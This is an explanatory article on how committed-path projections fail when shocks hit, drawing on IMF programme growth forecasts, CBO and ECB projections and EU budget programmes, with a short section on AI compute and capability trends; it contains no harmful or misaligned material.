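# How reliable medium-term trend projections are when sudden shocks hit

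## What a committed-path projection is, and how a shock breaks it

A committed-path projection is a statement of what will happen if someone keeps to a plan. The plan may be a government's budget, an industry's schedule for new products, or AI companies' plans for building and training. Such projections often cover the medium term, three to ten years ahead. Their reliability depends on whether the plan is kept and whether the reasoning from plan to outcome is sound. A recession, an embargo or an accident can disrupt the plan or invalidate the reasoning.

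The International Monetary Fund (IMF) makes projections of this kind when it lends. A borrowing government signs a Letter of Intent listing the reforms it will carry out, and IMF staff then project the country's budget balance and other totals for the next few years. *Macroeconomic Adjustment in IMF-Supported Programs* (Atoian, Conway and colleagues, 2004), a background paper for the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, defines a forecast as the best possible prediction of what will occur at a given time, and a projection as a prediction that assumes the government undertakes and completes every reform in the Letter of Intent. The two differ when the best prediction is that the government will only partly carry out the reforms.

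In their notation, a projection and a forecast differ only in the policy term. The forecaster's model is f, the available information is X and policy is s. The projection is f(X, ŝ), where ŝ is the policy the government promised. The forecast is f(X, sᵉ), where sᵉ is the policy the forecaster expects. Conditioning on a plan means using ŝ even if the forecaster doubts that the government will deliver it. If a government promises measures worth four points of GDP, and a forecaster thinks full and half delivery are equally likely, the projection assumes four points and the forecast assumes three.

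The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget projections for the US Congress, must by statute leave future changes of law out of its ten-year baseline, and CBO (2021) warned that the baseline "is not a forecast of future budgetary outcomes". The office also ignores changes in administrative policy until the Administration has taken clear, official and public action. *The Accuracy of CBO's Budget Projections for Fiscal Year 2025* (CBO, 2026) shows how this rule affected the measured error when tariffs rose. In January 2025 the office projected $76 billion of customs duties for the fiscal year, based on the tariffs then in place. The Administration raised tariffs from February, and the government collected $195 billion. The deficit was $101 billion smaller than projected with customs duties included but $13 billion larger with them excluded, so the direction of the error depends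 on whether one counts the broken tariff assumption as an error. By convention the office removes the estimated effects of later laws before it measures errors, but it leaves the tariff changes in because it finds administrative changes hard to separate from other factors.

Climate science distinguishes projections from forecasts in much the same way. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) describes projections as conditional on assumptions "that may or may not be realized", in a glossary entry reprinted in *Projection* by Switzerland's National Centre for Climate Services. A projection becomes a forecast when someone labels it "most likely", according to the IPCC's *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*.

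Ahlburg and Lutz (1999), in their introduction to *Frontiers of Population Forecasting*, call the distinction between projections and forecasts false. They point out that a projection, defined as the output of stated assumptions, is correct unless the arithmetic is wrong, so nobody could ever hold a demographer responsible for a bad one. Yet demographers publish only a few of the many projections they could compute, presumably the ones they find likely, and users treat the middle one as a forecast. The objection is fair when analysts choose the assumptions themselves. It is weaker when the assumption is someone else's published plan, because outsiders can check afterwards whether the planner kept to it. Even then, a projection that doesn't state the chance of the plan failing is an incomplete forecast, and most readers will use it as a complete one.

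### Four sources of a miss

Forecast error is the outcome minus the projected value, so a growth projection that was too high gives a negative error. (Atoian and colleagues subtract the other way round, which reverses their signs.) They trace the error to four sources, and a cut-down version of their algebra shows where each one enters. Let the outcome depend on a starting value x, on the policy s that the government really follows, and on a remainder ε:

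outcome = αx + βs + ε

The forecaster does not know the true coefficients α and β and uses a and b. The recorded starting value is off by η, and the policy is the promised one:

projection = a(x + η) + bŝ

Subtracting gives

outcome − projection = [(α − a)x + (β − b)s] + b(s − ŝ) − aη + ε

The square bracket is the error from a wrong model. The term b(s − ŝ) is the error from a plan not carried out, calculated as the gap between delivered and promised policy multiplied by the effect that the model gives to policy. The term −aη is the error from wrong starting data. Statistical offices revise national accounts long after the period they cover, and Atoian and colleagues judged wrong starting data the largest contributor overall in the programmes they studied. Everything else falls into ε, which they call random error. It includes ordinary year-to-year noise as well as shocks, meaning sudden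 events from outside the projection's assumptions that change the course of the series.

The size of a projection's error doesn't show what caused it. Suppose a projection has an industry's stock of computing capacity growing fivefold a year for four years, from 1 unit to 625, but the stock reaches only 125. The true starting stock may have been 0.2 units, with every later step going as planned. Growth may have been about 3.3x a year throughout because the model overestimated how much capacity the money would buy. The companies may have shelved a year's construction, or an embargo may have stopped deliveries for a year. The error is −500 units in every case. Errors can also cancel. If companies carry out only half of a plan during an unexpected boom, the stock may still match the projection exactly.

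Shocks can also affect the other terms. A recession can make a government abandon its plan, and the resulting gap in s − ŝ looks the same as if the government had abandoned the plan without a shock. Atoian and colleagues faced this problem when they measured policy by government consumption and the real exchange rate. They found gaps between promise and outcome but did not treat them as failures to meet the programme's conditions, because a shock could have worsened both measures even where a government had done all it promised. An event can also change α and β themselves. Economists call this a structural break. The process behind the series has changed, so a model fitted to earlier data is now wrong, however well it used to fit.

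An analyst with more information can partly separate the causes of a forecast miss. The European Central Bank (ECB) bases its projections for the euro area more on technical assumptions than on promises. Its staff take the path of oil prices from futures markets, for example, and hold exchange rates constant. *The performance of the Eurosystem/ECB staff macroeconomic projections since the financial crisis* (Lambrias and Page, 2019) uses the responses built into the central bank's models to estimate how much of each past miss followed from wrong assumptions about oil, exchange rates, interest rates, share prices and foreign demand. The rest of each miss combines the effects of a wrong model, domestic policy and staff judgement. Lambrias and Page also found that the ECB, other international institutions and private forecasters all missed inflation in the same direction at the same times between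 2010 and 2018. They took this as a sign of a common cause, either an unforeseeable shock or a change in economic relationships, rather than poor judgement by one staff. The comparison is useful, but it cannot distinguish a shock from a flaw that every forecaster's model shares.

### Level drop, delay and slope change

The size of a shock's effect several years later depends heavily on the kind of change it leaves in the series. In a level drop, the series falls once, then grows at its old rate from the lower point. In a delay, growth stops for a time, then resumes at the old rate. In a slope change, the growth rate changes lastingly.

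The table uses the earlier example of a stock of computing capacity that should grow fivefold a year. Each shock hits just after the end of year 1. The level drop removes half the stock once, the delay stops any additions during year 2, and the slope change permanently lowers growth to 2.5x a year.

| End of year | Plan | Level drop | Delay | Slope change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
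| 2 | 25 | 12.5 | 5 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 125 | 62.5 | 25 | 31 |
| 4 | 625 | 312 | 125 | 78 |
| 8 | 391,000 | 195,000 | 78,000 | 3,050 |

Losing half of everything is the mildest of these shocks, though it sounds like the worst. At fivefold annual growth a stock doubles in about five months (log 2 / log 5 = 0.43 years), so the industry recovers the loss in that time but stays five months behind the plan permanently. The one-year halt leaves it permanently one year behind. Once growth resumes, a delay is equivalent to a drop in level, and the one-year halt leaves the stock at a fifth of the plan instead of half.

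The slope change works differently because the series never returns to its old growth rate. The stock halves relative to the plan with each further year. At the end of year 4 it is an eighth of the plan, a level the plan had passed 1.3 years earlier. By the end of year 8 it is 1/128 of the plan, three years behind. The lag is longer when measured by how late the series reaches a given target. It reaches 625 units only after about 6.3 years, 2.3 years late, because it has to make up the shortfall at the reduced rate.

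Statisticians who study interruptions in a series put the change of level and the change of slope into one equation. In *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies* it takes the form

Y = β₀ + β₁t + β₂D + β₃(t − T)D + error

where T is the date of the interruption and D is 0 before it and 1 after it. The coefficient β₂ is the change in level and β₃ the change in slope, both measured against the old trend extended past the break. For a series that grows by multiplication, Y should be the logarithm. The loss of half the stock then gives β₂ = log ½, and the cut from 5x to 2.5x gives β₃ = log ½ per year. After exactly one year the two have done the same damage, which is why 12.5 appears twice in the row for year 2. An analyst with only that row could not tell a temporary loss from a permanent slowdown, and would probably pick the delay as the worst of the three.

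Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, modelled the crash of 1929 as a sudden change in the level of American economic series and the oil shock of 1973 as a change in the slope of postwar output. He also showed that when a series fluctuates around a steady trend with a single break of either kind, the standard tests fail to rule out the hypothesis that every shock has a permanent effect. His conclusion that most of the series do return to trend holds only if one treats 1929 and 1973 as events from outside the process, which a forecaster in 1928 could not have done. Statistical remedies for breaks also work best with data from after the event.

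The growth rate of a series determines whether a sudden loss or a lasting slowdown does more damage to a projection. In an economy that grows 3% a year, losing half of output would set it back more than 23 years, while a fall in growth from 3% to 2% would leave output only 9% below the old path after ten years. For a stock that grows fivefold a year, the slowdown does more damage. Losing half the stock sets it back about five months, but a slowdown from 5x to 4x a year leaves it at 41% of the planned level after four years and about a tenth after ten. This gap compounds because the fraction of the planned level remaining after t years is the ratio of the new yearly multiple to the old one, raised to the power t. If a series instead adds a fixed amount each year, and that amount falls from five units to four, its total gain stays a fifth below the planned gain.

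Shocks can also push outcomes above a projection. The American tariff increases pushed revenue far above its projection, and Lambrias and Page found that the fall in oil prices gave euro-area growth an unexpected lift in 2015. In the computing example, a rise in growth from 5x to 10x after the first year would end at 5,000 units, eight times the plan, just as the cut to 2.5x ended at an eighth of it. In units, the upward surprise is eight times the size of the downward one. If a forecaster gave the two equal chances, the average outcome would be well above the plan, even if the forecaster was not optimistic about the typical case. Broken plans err more often in one direction, because governments and companies seldom deliver more than they announced. A record of half-kept plans will therefore tend to show optimism bias, with outcomes that are on average worse than projected.

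### AI projections as committed-path projections

Projections of AI progress mostly concern three quantities. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR, is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number per model, with more credit for doing well on harder benchmarks.

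ECI grew out of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates model ability and benchmark difficulty on one scale so that researchers can extend the trend and look for sudden accelerations. ECI is measured in points, so a change in its slope means more or fewer points gained per year. The multiplication in the table above therefore applies only to compute and time horizons.

A trend line through past AI training runs assumes a plan, which may be unstated, even though no AI company signs a Letter of Intent. Training compute grew as it did because companies raised their capital expenditure (capex, the money spent on buildings, chips and equipment), manufacturers could supply the chips, and neither governments nor the companies' own safety rules blocked the next run. Anyone who extends the line assumes that all of this will continue. In the IMF paper's notation, the forecaster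 has filled in ŝ without writing it down, so a later miss is harder to explain than one in a government programme that publishes figures for each year. A cancelled data centre is a plan not carried out, and an export ban is a shock. A company's decision to halt training after an accident could count as either, depending on whether the analysis starts with the accident or the decision.

Capability also responds to a break less directly than compute does. A fire that destroyed half the world's AI chips would cause a level drop in compute capacity, but the best score on record would not fall, because the models already trained would keep their scores. The loss would show up later as a delay before the next record.

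## Growth projections in IMF-supported programmes

Governments that borrow from the IMF publish their plans, and the IMF may announce two dozen of a programme's figures when it approves the loan. Economists, many of them on the IMF's staff, have compared these figures with outcomes for programmes going back to 1989.

IMF staff usually build the figures by financial programming, a method that links growth, inflation, money, the budget and foreign trade through accounting identities. Baqir, Ramcharan and Sahay (2005) describe the steps in *IMF Programs and Growth*. Staff first set targets for growth and inflation, which together imply the money value of next year's output. They then estimate how much money the public will want to hold, often by assuming a velocity (yearly output divided by the stock of money), which gives a ceiling on the money supply. The banking system's foreign assets, which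 have their own target, back part of that money, and domestic credit is limited to the rest. When the government borrows from the banks to cover its deficit, private firms have less credit to invest, so staff also set a ceiling on the deficit.

Suppose the target for next year's output is 1,100 units of currency and the staff assume a velocity of 4. The money stock can then reach 275 units. With foreign assets of 75, the banks can lend 200 at home, and a government that takes 80 leaves 120 for private firms. If it takes 110, firms get 90, and growth should suffer. If velocity were actually 3.7, the public would want to hold 297 units, so the ceiling of 275 would squeeze the economy more than intended. Baqir and his co-authors found that programmes tended to assume too high a velocity, and that growth fell further short in those that did.

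IMF staff start with a growth target, then choose limits on money and the deficit that are consistent with it. The arithmetic can show that a set of policies allows 4% growth, but not that such growth is likely. Staff also use other tools, such as estimated equations for imports and investment, and then negotiate the result with the government. Musso and Phillips (2002), in *Comparing Projections and Outcomes of IMF-Supported Programs*, point out that the two sides publish a single set of figures even though they are unlikely to always expect the same outcome. They also report that IMF staff avoid the word "forecast" even in private and talk about "the program numbers" instead.

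### Indonesia, Korea and Thailand in 1997–98

In 1997 the IMF approved loans to Indonesia, Korea and Thailand for programmes that projected continued near-term growth. GDP contracted sharply in all three. IMF staff had also projected continued current account deficits in Korea and Thailand (the current account is roughly the balance of trade plus income from abroad). Both countries instead ran large surpluses, because investors were pulling their money out and a country that can't borrow abroad has to cut its imports to what its exports will pay for.

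The staff wrote these projections after the crisis had begun, since it was the reason for the loans. This is normal for IMF programmes. Carrière-Swallow and Marzluf (2021), in *Macrofinancial Causes of Optimism in Growth Forecasts*, note that programme forecasters seldom have to foresee the initial shock. They have to judge how deep the downturn will be and how strong the recovery. In East Asia the staff misjudged this, so it would be too generous to blame the whole error on an unforeseeable event.

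Musso and Phillips report that some critics at the time thought the IMF had misunderstood the East Asian economies and the kind of crisis they faced. Others suspected that it had published optimistic figures on purpose to reassure investors. If markets think the IMF knows more than they do, an optimistic projection might persuade some investors to stay, but only until they notice that the projections are always optimistic. The first explanation calls for better economics, whereas under the second the IMF might have had a private forecast that was close to the truth.

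Another possible explanation, which Musso and Phillips discuss in general terms, is that forecasters publish the most likely outcome rather than the average of the possible outcomes. When capital is fleeing a country, confidence may return quickly or not at all, so the likely outcomes fall into two clusters. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the economy grows 3% and a 40% chance that it shrinks 7%. The average is a fall of 1%, so a forecaster who publishes 3% growth will usually be right but will still look optimistic on average. If this is what happened, the median error should be close to zero even though the mean error is well below zero.

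Musso and Phillips looked for this pattern in 54 programmes approved between 1993 and 1997. In the first programme year, growth was on average 0.75 points below projection, which was not statistically significant, and the median gap was only 0.08 points. They then separated out "big programs", those with very large IMF loans, heavy private foreign debt or an emerging-market economy. Four definitions of this category gave groups of 12 to 19 programmes, in which growth fell short by 1.9 to 2.6 points on average. In three of the four groups, the median shortfall was between 2.2 and 3.0 points. Large shortfalls were therefore typical of big programmes, so the two-cluster explanation doesn't fit them well.

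Big programmes also tended to end the year with a stronger current account and weaker capital inflows than projected, as in East Asia. So the 1997 misses look extreme compared with programmes in general, but much less unusual compared with other large rescues. The comparison is partly circular because the East Asian programmes are among the big ones, and a few collapses can greatly change the average of 15 cases. The medians are better evidence here because a few collapses affect them much less.

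### Greece and the effect of planned austerity

Greece's programme of May 2010 required several years of spending cuts and tax rises. Because Greece used the euro, it could not devalue its currency to help exports. The IMF staff's medium-term projection had the economy growing again in 2012, but output was still falling in 2013.

These projections depend heavily on the fiscal multiplier, the amount of output lost for each unit by which a government reduces its deficit. If the staff use too low a multiplier, they will project too much growth even when the government does everything it promised. This is the model error (β − b)s from the previous section. If the staff assume a multiplier of 0.5 and the true one is 1, a country that tightens by 2% of GDP will grow 1 point less than projected, and one that tightens by 6% will grow 3 points less.

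In 2013, Olivier Blanchard and Daniel Leigh of the IMF tested whether forecasters had used the right fiscal multiplier by comparing growth forecast errors with planned austerity in 26 advanced European economies in 2010–11. Forecasters already knew the austerity plans, so if their multiplier was right, their errors should have been unrelated to the size of the plans. According to the summary in *Optimism Bias in Growth Forecasts* (Ismail, Perrelli and Yang, 2020), growth fell further below forecast where governments planned more austerity. Blanchard and Leigh concluded that forecasters had underestimated the multiplier. They suggested that austerity reduced growth more than usual because interest rates were already near zero, banks were weak and the economies had a lot of idle capacity.

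Governments cutting less than they promised can't easily explain this result. Smaller cuts take less spending out of the economy, so on the same reasoning growth should be higher than projected. A more serious objection is that the governments with the largest planned adjustments were often those in the deepest trouble. Greece had both a huge adjustment to make and a financial crisis, and its figures alone cannot show how much each affected growth.

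Ismail and his co-authors repeated the exercise on a much larger set of IMF forecasts, made between 2003 and 2017 for countries with and without programmes. They called a planned fiscal adjustment large if it exceeded the country's own average by at least half a standard deviation. About 63% of programme forecasts included a large adjustment in at least one of the first three years, compared with 38% of forecasts for other countries. In both groups, growth forecasts were more optimistic when the planned adjustment was large, and the optimism rose more than proportionally with the size of the adjustment. The researchers suggest this is because the first cuts can remove wasteful spending, while later ones reach activities that contribute more to output.

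Planned adjustment predicted actual adjustment well. The part of actual adjustment that the plans predicted was also associated with optimistic growth forecasts, more strongly in programmes than elsewhere, as one would expect if IMF staff had the multiplier wrong.

The evidence that planned austerity has an extra effect in programmes is weaker. In the main regression, this effect was significant only at the 10% level, and it lost significance when Ismail and colleagues excluded the financial crisis and split the remaining years into two periods. The effect of large adjustments in general remained significant. Carrière-Swallow and Marzluf studied programmes from 2000 to 2019 and found that underestimated multipliers may have contributed, but could not establish this statistically. Underestimated multipliers are therefore a good explanation for the forecast errors in the euro-area crisis and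 a reasonable suspicion whenever a government plans an unusually large adjustment.

### The wider record

The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office examined the question again in 2014 in several studies, whose results Ismail and colleagues summarise. One study covers growth forecasts three to five years ahead in the *World Economic Outlook*, the IMF's twice-yearly forecasts for its member countries. Another covers forecasts for the current and following year in 103 programmes. The table includes their results alongside the other main findings.

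| Study | Sample | Horizon | How far growth fell below projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baqir and colleagues | Programmes in 94 countries, 1989–2002 | One year ahead | 0.9 points on average |
| Musso and Phillips | 54 programmes, 1993–97 | First programme year | 0.75 points on average, not significant; 1.9 to 2.6 in big programmes |
| Evaluation office, 2014 | *World Economic Outlook*, 1990–2012 | Three to five years | 0.44 to 0.76 points on average; median 0.14 to 0.41 |
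| Evaluation office, 2014 | 103 programmes, 2002–11 | Current and next year | Significant for exceptionally large loans, small for others |
| Carrière-Swallow and Marzluf | 306 programmes, 2000–2019 | Two years | 0.76 points a year on average; median 0.4 |
| Ismail and colleagues | Countries with and without programmes, 2003–17 | Up to five years | About 0.2 points more for each year of horizon |

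None of these samples shows pessimism on average, but individual errors vary widely. In the sample of 306 programmes, the standard deviation of the error was 3.9 points, about five times the average bias. A quarter of the projections were within 0.68 points of the outcome. Kim and colleagues also found optimism in a 2021 background paper for the evaluation office's report on growth and adjustment in programmes.

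The upward bias in growth projections increases with the forecast horizon. In the programmes that Baqir, Ramcharan and Sahay studied, growth fell short of projections by 0.2 percentage points when staff made the projection within the same year, 0.9 points at one to two years, 1.3 at two to three, and 1.9 at three to four. Ismail and colleagues' estimate of 0.2 points for each added year would make the growth forecast for the fifth year about one point too high. If the excess rises evenly from 0.2 points to 1 point, output after five years is about 3% below the projected level. That is a substantial error for a government whose borrowing plans rely on the projection, yet the bias would be hard to notice in a single year's figures.

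Growth forecasts in IMF programmes are not clearly worse than other IMF forecasts. Before controlling for other factors, Ismail and colleagues found programme forecasts slightly less optimistic than forecasts for countries without a programme. The evaluation office found that medium-term forecasts were too high by 0.15 to 0.30 points in countries that had never had a programme and by 0.27 to 0.88 points in those that had. But among countries with a programme history, forecasts made during a programme were less optimistic than those made outside one. This suggests that much of the bias arises in forecasts for crisis-prone countries, whether or not the IMF is lending to them.

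Findings on large loans differ. The evaluation office's results for 2002–11 agree with those of Musso and Phillips, who found the bias concentrated in big programmes. Baqir and colleagues found smaller growth errors in the largest loans of 1989–2002 than in other loans of the same type. They also found that these programmes required less fiscal adjustment and that some allowed the deficit to widen. If planned adjustment makes projections more optimistic, as the later work suggests, this could explain part of the disagreement, but the studies also use different periods and cut-offs for large loans.

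### A warning that forecasters could have seen

Carrière-Swallow and Marzluf found that credit data available before a programme began helped predict the error in its growth projections. They measured how far bank credit to private borrowers, as a share of GDP, stood above its recent trend, and how much this gap had widened in the two years before the programme. Where the gap had widened by one standard deviation more, about 8 percentage points, growth over the next two years was about 0.6 points a year further below projection, leaving output about 1.2% lower than the staff had expected. The relationship was roughly twice as strong among programmes whose projections proved too optimistic.

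Statisticians often revise GDP figures after publishing them, and a trend fitted to the whole series would include information from later years. The two economists therefore used the GDP figures available just before each programme and computed the trend only from earlier years, so a forecaster could have calculated the same number at the time. They had enough data to do this for 218 of the 306 programmes.

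They considered two ways a credit boom might lead to a forecast miss even if forecasters read the boom correctly. The IMF might respond to booms with tighter policies and underestimate how much these reduce growth, or governments might be less willing to carry out those policies. They found evidence against both and concluded that forecasters probably underestimate how strongly credit falls back towards its trend. The same mistake appears, with a smaller effect, in the IMF's ordinary forecasts and in private forecasts. In the terms of the previous section, this is an error in the model. Part of the damage from financial crashes in these programmes was predictable from the boom before them, even though such crashes may look like outside shocks.

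Musso and Phillips had earlier tested 17 pieces of information known in advance and found none that predicted growth errors. Their list included foreign private debt but not the domestic credit gap. They warned that such a test can fail because the researcher didn't look at the right variable, and that seems to have happened. They also found that programme growth projections had some value. In their main sample, the typical error was less than half what it would have been if the staff had repeated the previous year's growth rate, though it helped that the staff made most of these projections partway through the year.

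### Splitting the errors into data, model and policy

The background paper by Atoian and colleagues, first presented at a conference in 2003, goes furthest in separating the causes of projection errors. It covers 175 programmes approved between 1993 and 2001. It examines the government's budget balance and the current account, both as shares of GDP, so its results don't apply directly to growth. The budget figures show that the projections went wrong quickly.

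| Year | Programmes | Projected improvement in budget balance (% of GDP) | Actual improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of approval | 175 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| One year later | 147 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| Two years later | 115 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Three years later | 79 | 3.5 | 1.1 |

Each figure is the change since the year before the programme. In the year of approval, governments delivered most of the improvement planned for that year, but on average they barely advanced afterwards. Three years later, they had achieved about a third of the improvement planned for that point. The current account fell further short of projections. The staff projected that it would improve by 1.3% of GDP over the same period, but it worsened by 1.4%. Longer horizons cover fewer programmes, but each row compares projections and outcomes for the same programmes.

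To find the causes, Atoian and colleagues first used historical data to estimate an equation relating each year's change in the budget balance to recent changes, the current account, and how far the balance stood from what was normal for that country. On average, countries closed 82% of this gap within a year. They then fitted the same equation to the staff's projections. In the projections, countries closed only 44% of the gap within a year. They used the difference between the two equations to measure how far the staff's implicit model departed from how these economies behaved.

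When IMF staff wrote the programmes, they believed that the average current-account deficit in the preceding year had been 5.1% of GDP, but later data showed it was 6.2%. A larger deficit tends to produce a larger rebound, so staff using the lower figure projected too little improvement for the first year. The average error in the starting budget figures was much smaller, although errors for individual countries could be large.

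For policy, the paper used the gaps in government consumption and the real exchange rate. Both depend on the economy as well as affecting it, so the paper used a two-stage regression to reduce the resulting bias. It then multiplied each estimated effect by the average value of its variable to calculate how much of the average miss that variable accounted for.

For the current account, wrong starting data accounted for 45% of the average first-year error, the model for 17% and policy for about 1%. For the budget balance, the model accounted for 166%, policy for 16% and starting data for minus 53%, because errors in the data happened to offset part of the model's optimistic bias. Differences between countries and years made up the remainder in both cases. The study's overall conclusion that starting data were the main problem is therefore a poor guide to the budget balance, where the model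 mattered more.

These percentages are also shares of a very small miss. The budget miss averaged only about 0.2% of GDP in the year of approval, compared with 2.4% three years later. The full split covers only that first year. Starting data should matter most at a short horizon, before later decisions and events take effect, so the split does little to explain why programmes went so far off course afterwards.

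The small share attributed to policy needs similar caution because Atoian and colleagues measure policy by government consumption, which leaves out taxes, public investment and transfers. Their measure would not capture a government's failure to collect a promised tax. Yet the evaluation office's study of fiscal adjustment in 133 programmes, which Ismail and colleagues also summarise, found that low revenue was the main problem in programmes with large planned adjustments. In Baqir and his co-authors' sample, by contrast, revenue was at or above target as a share of GDP and spending was too high, so it remains unclear which promises governments break.

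### What programme reviews repaired

IMF staff revise their projections when they review a programme, usually several times over its life. For programmes that had both, Atoian and colleagues compared the original projections with those from the first review. The revised projections tracked outcomes better for both the budget and the current account at every horizon, with the largest gains in the near term. The original current-account projections were slightly worse than a forecast of no change, but the revised ones were better. Much of the gain came from correcting the starting data, and the staff's implicit model had also changed.

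Reviews improved projections less for the later years. The spread of errors at longer horizons hardly narrowed, and in some cases widened. Even at the first review, the staff continued to project larger changes than actually occurred.

Ismail and colleagues found a similar pattern in growth projections during the financial crisis. Projections for 2008–10 were too optimistic when countries requested loans. Staff corrected them at the first or second review, but the optimism returned at later reviews. The evaluation office also found that first reviews, which usually come three to six months into a programme, tended to correct the initial growth bias. Reviews can evidently update projections for a downturn that is already in the data, but they seem much less effective at changing how forecasters think about the recovery, which matters most in a medium-term projection.

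### Bad years and agreed targets

In the IMF's defence, a few terrible years dominate many of the samples. Carrière-Swallow and Marzluf provide the best evidence. When they left out programmes approved in 2008 and 2019, the median shortfall in growth was only 0.07 points a year for ordinary loans from the IMF's general resources, which exclude the cheap loans reserved for poor countries. The 2019 programmes ran into the pandemic in their second year. The 32 programmes of all kinds approved in those two years had a median shortfall of nearly 3.1 points. The evaluation office likewise found that the bias in short-term forecasts disappeared when it dropped recession years.

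The defence holds for ordinary years. But the median does not show the size of the worst misses, and two bad approval years do not seem to account for the whole average. If the mean shortfall in the 32 crisis programmes was close to their median, they would contribute about 0.3 points to the overall average of 0.76, and the other 274 programmes would still average a shortfall of about half a point. This estimate is rough because means and medians can differ a lot in data with such extreme values. Some of the remaining misses came from poor countries with recent armed conflict, which is another kind of shock.

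Leaving out bad years also requires hindsight. Nobody approving a loan in early 2019 could have known to exclude 2020. But a forecaster could know that global crises happen from time to time, and a period of several years is more likely to include one. Anyone who uses the central projection as a forecast therefore needs to lower it to allow for crises, even if the staff's projections are unbiased when no crisis occurs.

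The other defence is that a programme figure is a target agreed on the assumption that the programme is fully delivered, so it is unfair to judge it as a forecast. Baqir and colleagues tested this by asking how much of the growth shortfall remained when a government met its fiscal target. For each percentage point of GDP by which the budget balance missed its target, growth was about a quarter of a point lower. When the target was met exactly, growth was still 0.74 points below projection, compared with 0.89 points before they allowed for policy. Missed fiscal targets therefore explain about a sixth of the bias, and perhaps less, because weak growth can itself widen a deficit. Programmes also include other reforms, and failure to deliver those could explain more. Ismail and colleagues found no link between optimism and the number of reforms in a programme, but that count doesn't measure how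 important the reforms were or whether governments carried them out.

The different settings can explain why a better budget balance goes with more growth here but not in Blanchard and Leigh. Most of the countries Baqir and colleagues studied were developing or emerging economies, where government borrowing from banks can leave private firms short of credit. Europe in 2010–11 had near-zero interest rates and weak demand, so a smaller deficit freed up credit that few firms wanted. A multiplier estimated in one setting can be badly wrong in the other, and if IMF staff use it there, their forecast error will grow with the size of the planned budget adjustment.

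Ambitious targets might also push governments to do more than they otherwise would. Baqir and colleagues found some support for this. More ambitious fiscal targets went with higher growth even when governments missed them, although tighter monetary targets went with lower growth. The fiscal result justifies asking a government for more fiscal effort but not assuming high growth, because the growth projection is also used to assess whether debt is sustainable. The IMF may not lend to a country whose debt it judges unsustainable, and higher projected growth makes the same debt look more manageable. A government that wants the loan and IMF staff who want the programme approved therefore both have a reason to accept the higher number.

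Optimism may also do harm after the loan. Beaudry and Willems (2018), in *On the Macroeconomic Consequences of Over-Optimism*, found that countries were more likely to have recessions, fiscal problems and balance-of-payments difficulties when earlier growth expectations had been too high. To test whether optimism caused these problems, they used the assignments of IMF mission chiefs, who lead its work on each country, since some chiefs are more optimistic than others. Their explanation is that people who expect high growth borrow against it, and still owe the debt when the growth doesn't arrive.

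## European budget programmes and the shocks of 2008 and 2020

Most IMF programmes begin in a crisis, but the budget plans of European Union members also cover ordinary years, so they show how multi-year projections perform when no large shock hits. The Stability and Growth Pact, the EU's budget rules, required governments to submit a plan every year from 1998. Euro-area members submitted Stability Programmes, and the others submitted Convergence Programmes. Each programme gives the previous year's result, an estimate for the current year, and projections of growth, the deficit and public debt, usually for the next three years.

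Because the programmes overlap, an analyst can compare several programmes' figures for the same year. A government's 2015, 2016 and 2017 programmes all contain a debt projection for 2018, and its 2019 programme contains the first official outcome.

### How a recession and a government each move the debt ratio

Governments state their debt as a share of GDP, and this ratio can rise even if they borrow nothing. It changes from one year to the next as follows:

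b = b₋₁ / (1 + g) + i + p + s

Here b is this year's debt and b₋₁ is last year's, each as a percentage of that year's GDP, and g is nominal GDP growth, which includes inflation. As percentages of this year's GDP, i is interest payments, p is the primary deficit (the deficit before interest), and s is the stock-flow adjustment, which covers changes in debt that are not counted in the deficit. For example, if a government borrows to buy shares in a failing bank, its debt rises but its deficit does not, because it now owns the shares.

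An invented country has debt of 100% of GDP. Its government plans for 4% growth, interest of 3% of GDP and a primary surplus of 1%, so debt should fall to 98.2%. Instead, a recession shrinks GDP by 4%. This alone lifts the old debt to 104.2% of GDP, 8 points more than in the plan. Lower tax revenue and higher benefit payments add 4 points to the deficit, assuming each point of lost growth costs the budget half a point. The government also spends an unplanned 1% of GDP on a new scheme and 2% on rescuing a bank. Debt ends the year at 113.2%, 15 points above the plan. The growth shock accounts for 12 of these points, the bank rescue for 2, and the new scheme, the government's own departure from its plan, for 1.

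The deficit came in 5 points above plan. The recession caused 4 of those points, but a critic who looked only at the deficit figures could blame the government for all 5.

### How much of the error governments caused

Bachleitner and Prammer (2023) applied this kind of split to EU programmes from 2000 to 2021 in *Don't blame the government!?*, a working paper for the Austrian Fiscal Advisory Council. They left out Greece, which was missing many programmes, and Ireland, whose GDP is hard to measure. They compared each projection with the first published outcome, because later revisions often change the definitions as well as the figures.

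On average, governments projected that their debt ratio would be 1.4 points lower three years after the programme than in the year before it, but it was 3.75 points higher. In Belgium, France, Italy and Portugal, the four countries with high debt throughout the period, governments projected that the ratio would fall by about 3.5 points, but it rose by more than 6. As with growth in IMF programmes, the bias increased with the horizon. Projections for the current year were unbiased, but those for three years ahead were 4.13 points too low. The typical error three years ahead was only 15% smaller than that of assuming no change in the debt ratio.

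To separate the part of a deficit caused by a recession from the part caused by the government, Bachleitner and Prammer used the European Commission's estimates of how much each country's budget responds to real growth. They multiplied this response by the error in the growth projection and moved the result from the deficit column to the growth column. The table shows the averages after this adjustment for projections three years ahead, in percentage points of GDP.

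| Source of the error | All countries | Four high-debt countries | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong GDP projection | 1.67 | 3.87 | 1.19 |
| Stock-flow adjustments | 1.72 | 1.60 | 1.74 |
| Rest of the deficit error | 0.56 | 2.31 | 0.18 |
| Wrong starting debt | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Total | 4.13 | 7.99 | 3.29 |

Before this adjustment, the deficit seemed to explain almost half of the average error. Afterwards, the share that might be due to the government's own decisions was about 14% for all countries and 29% for the high-debt group. GDP errors affected the high-debt countries more, partly because, as in the invented example, the same recession raises a large debt ratio by more points than a small one. But their GDP projections were also more optimistic, by about 2 points at three years, while the other countries' projections had no clear bias.

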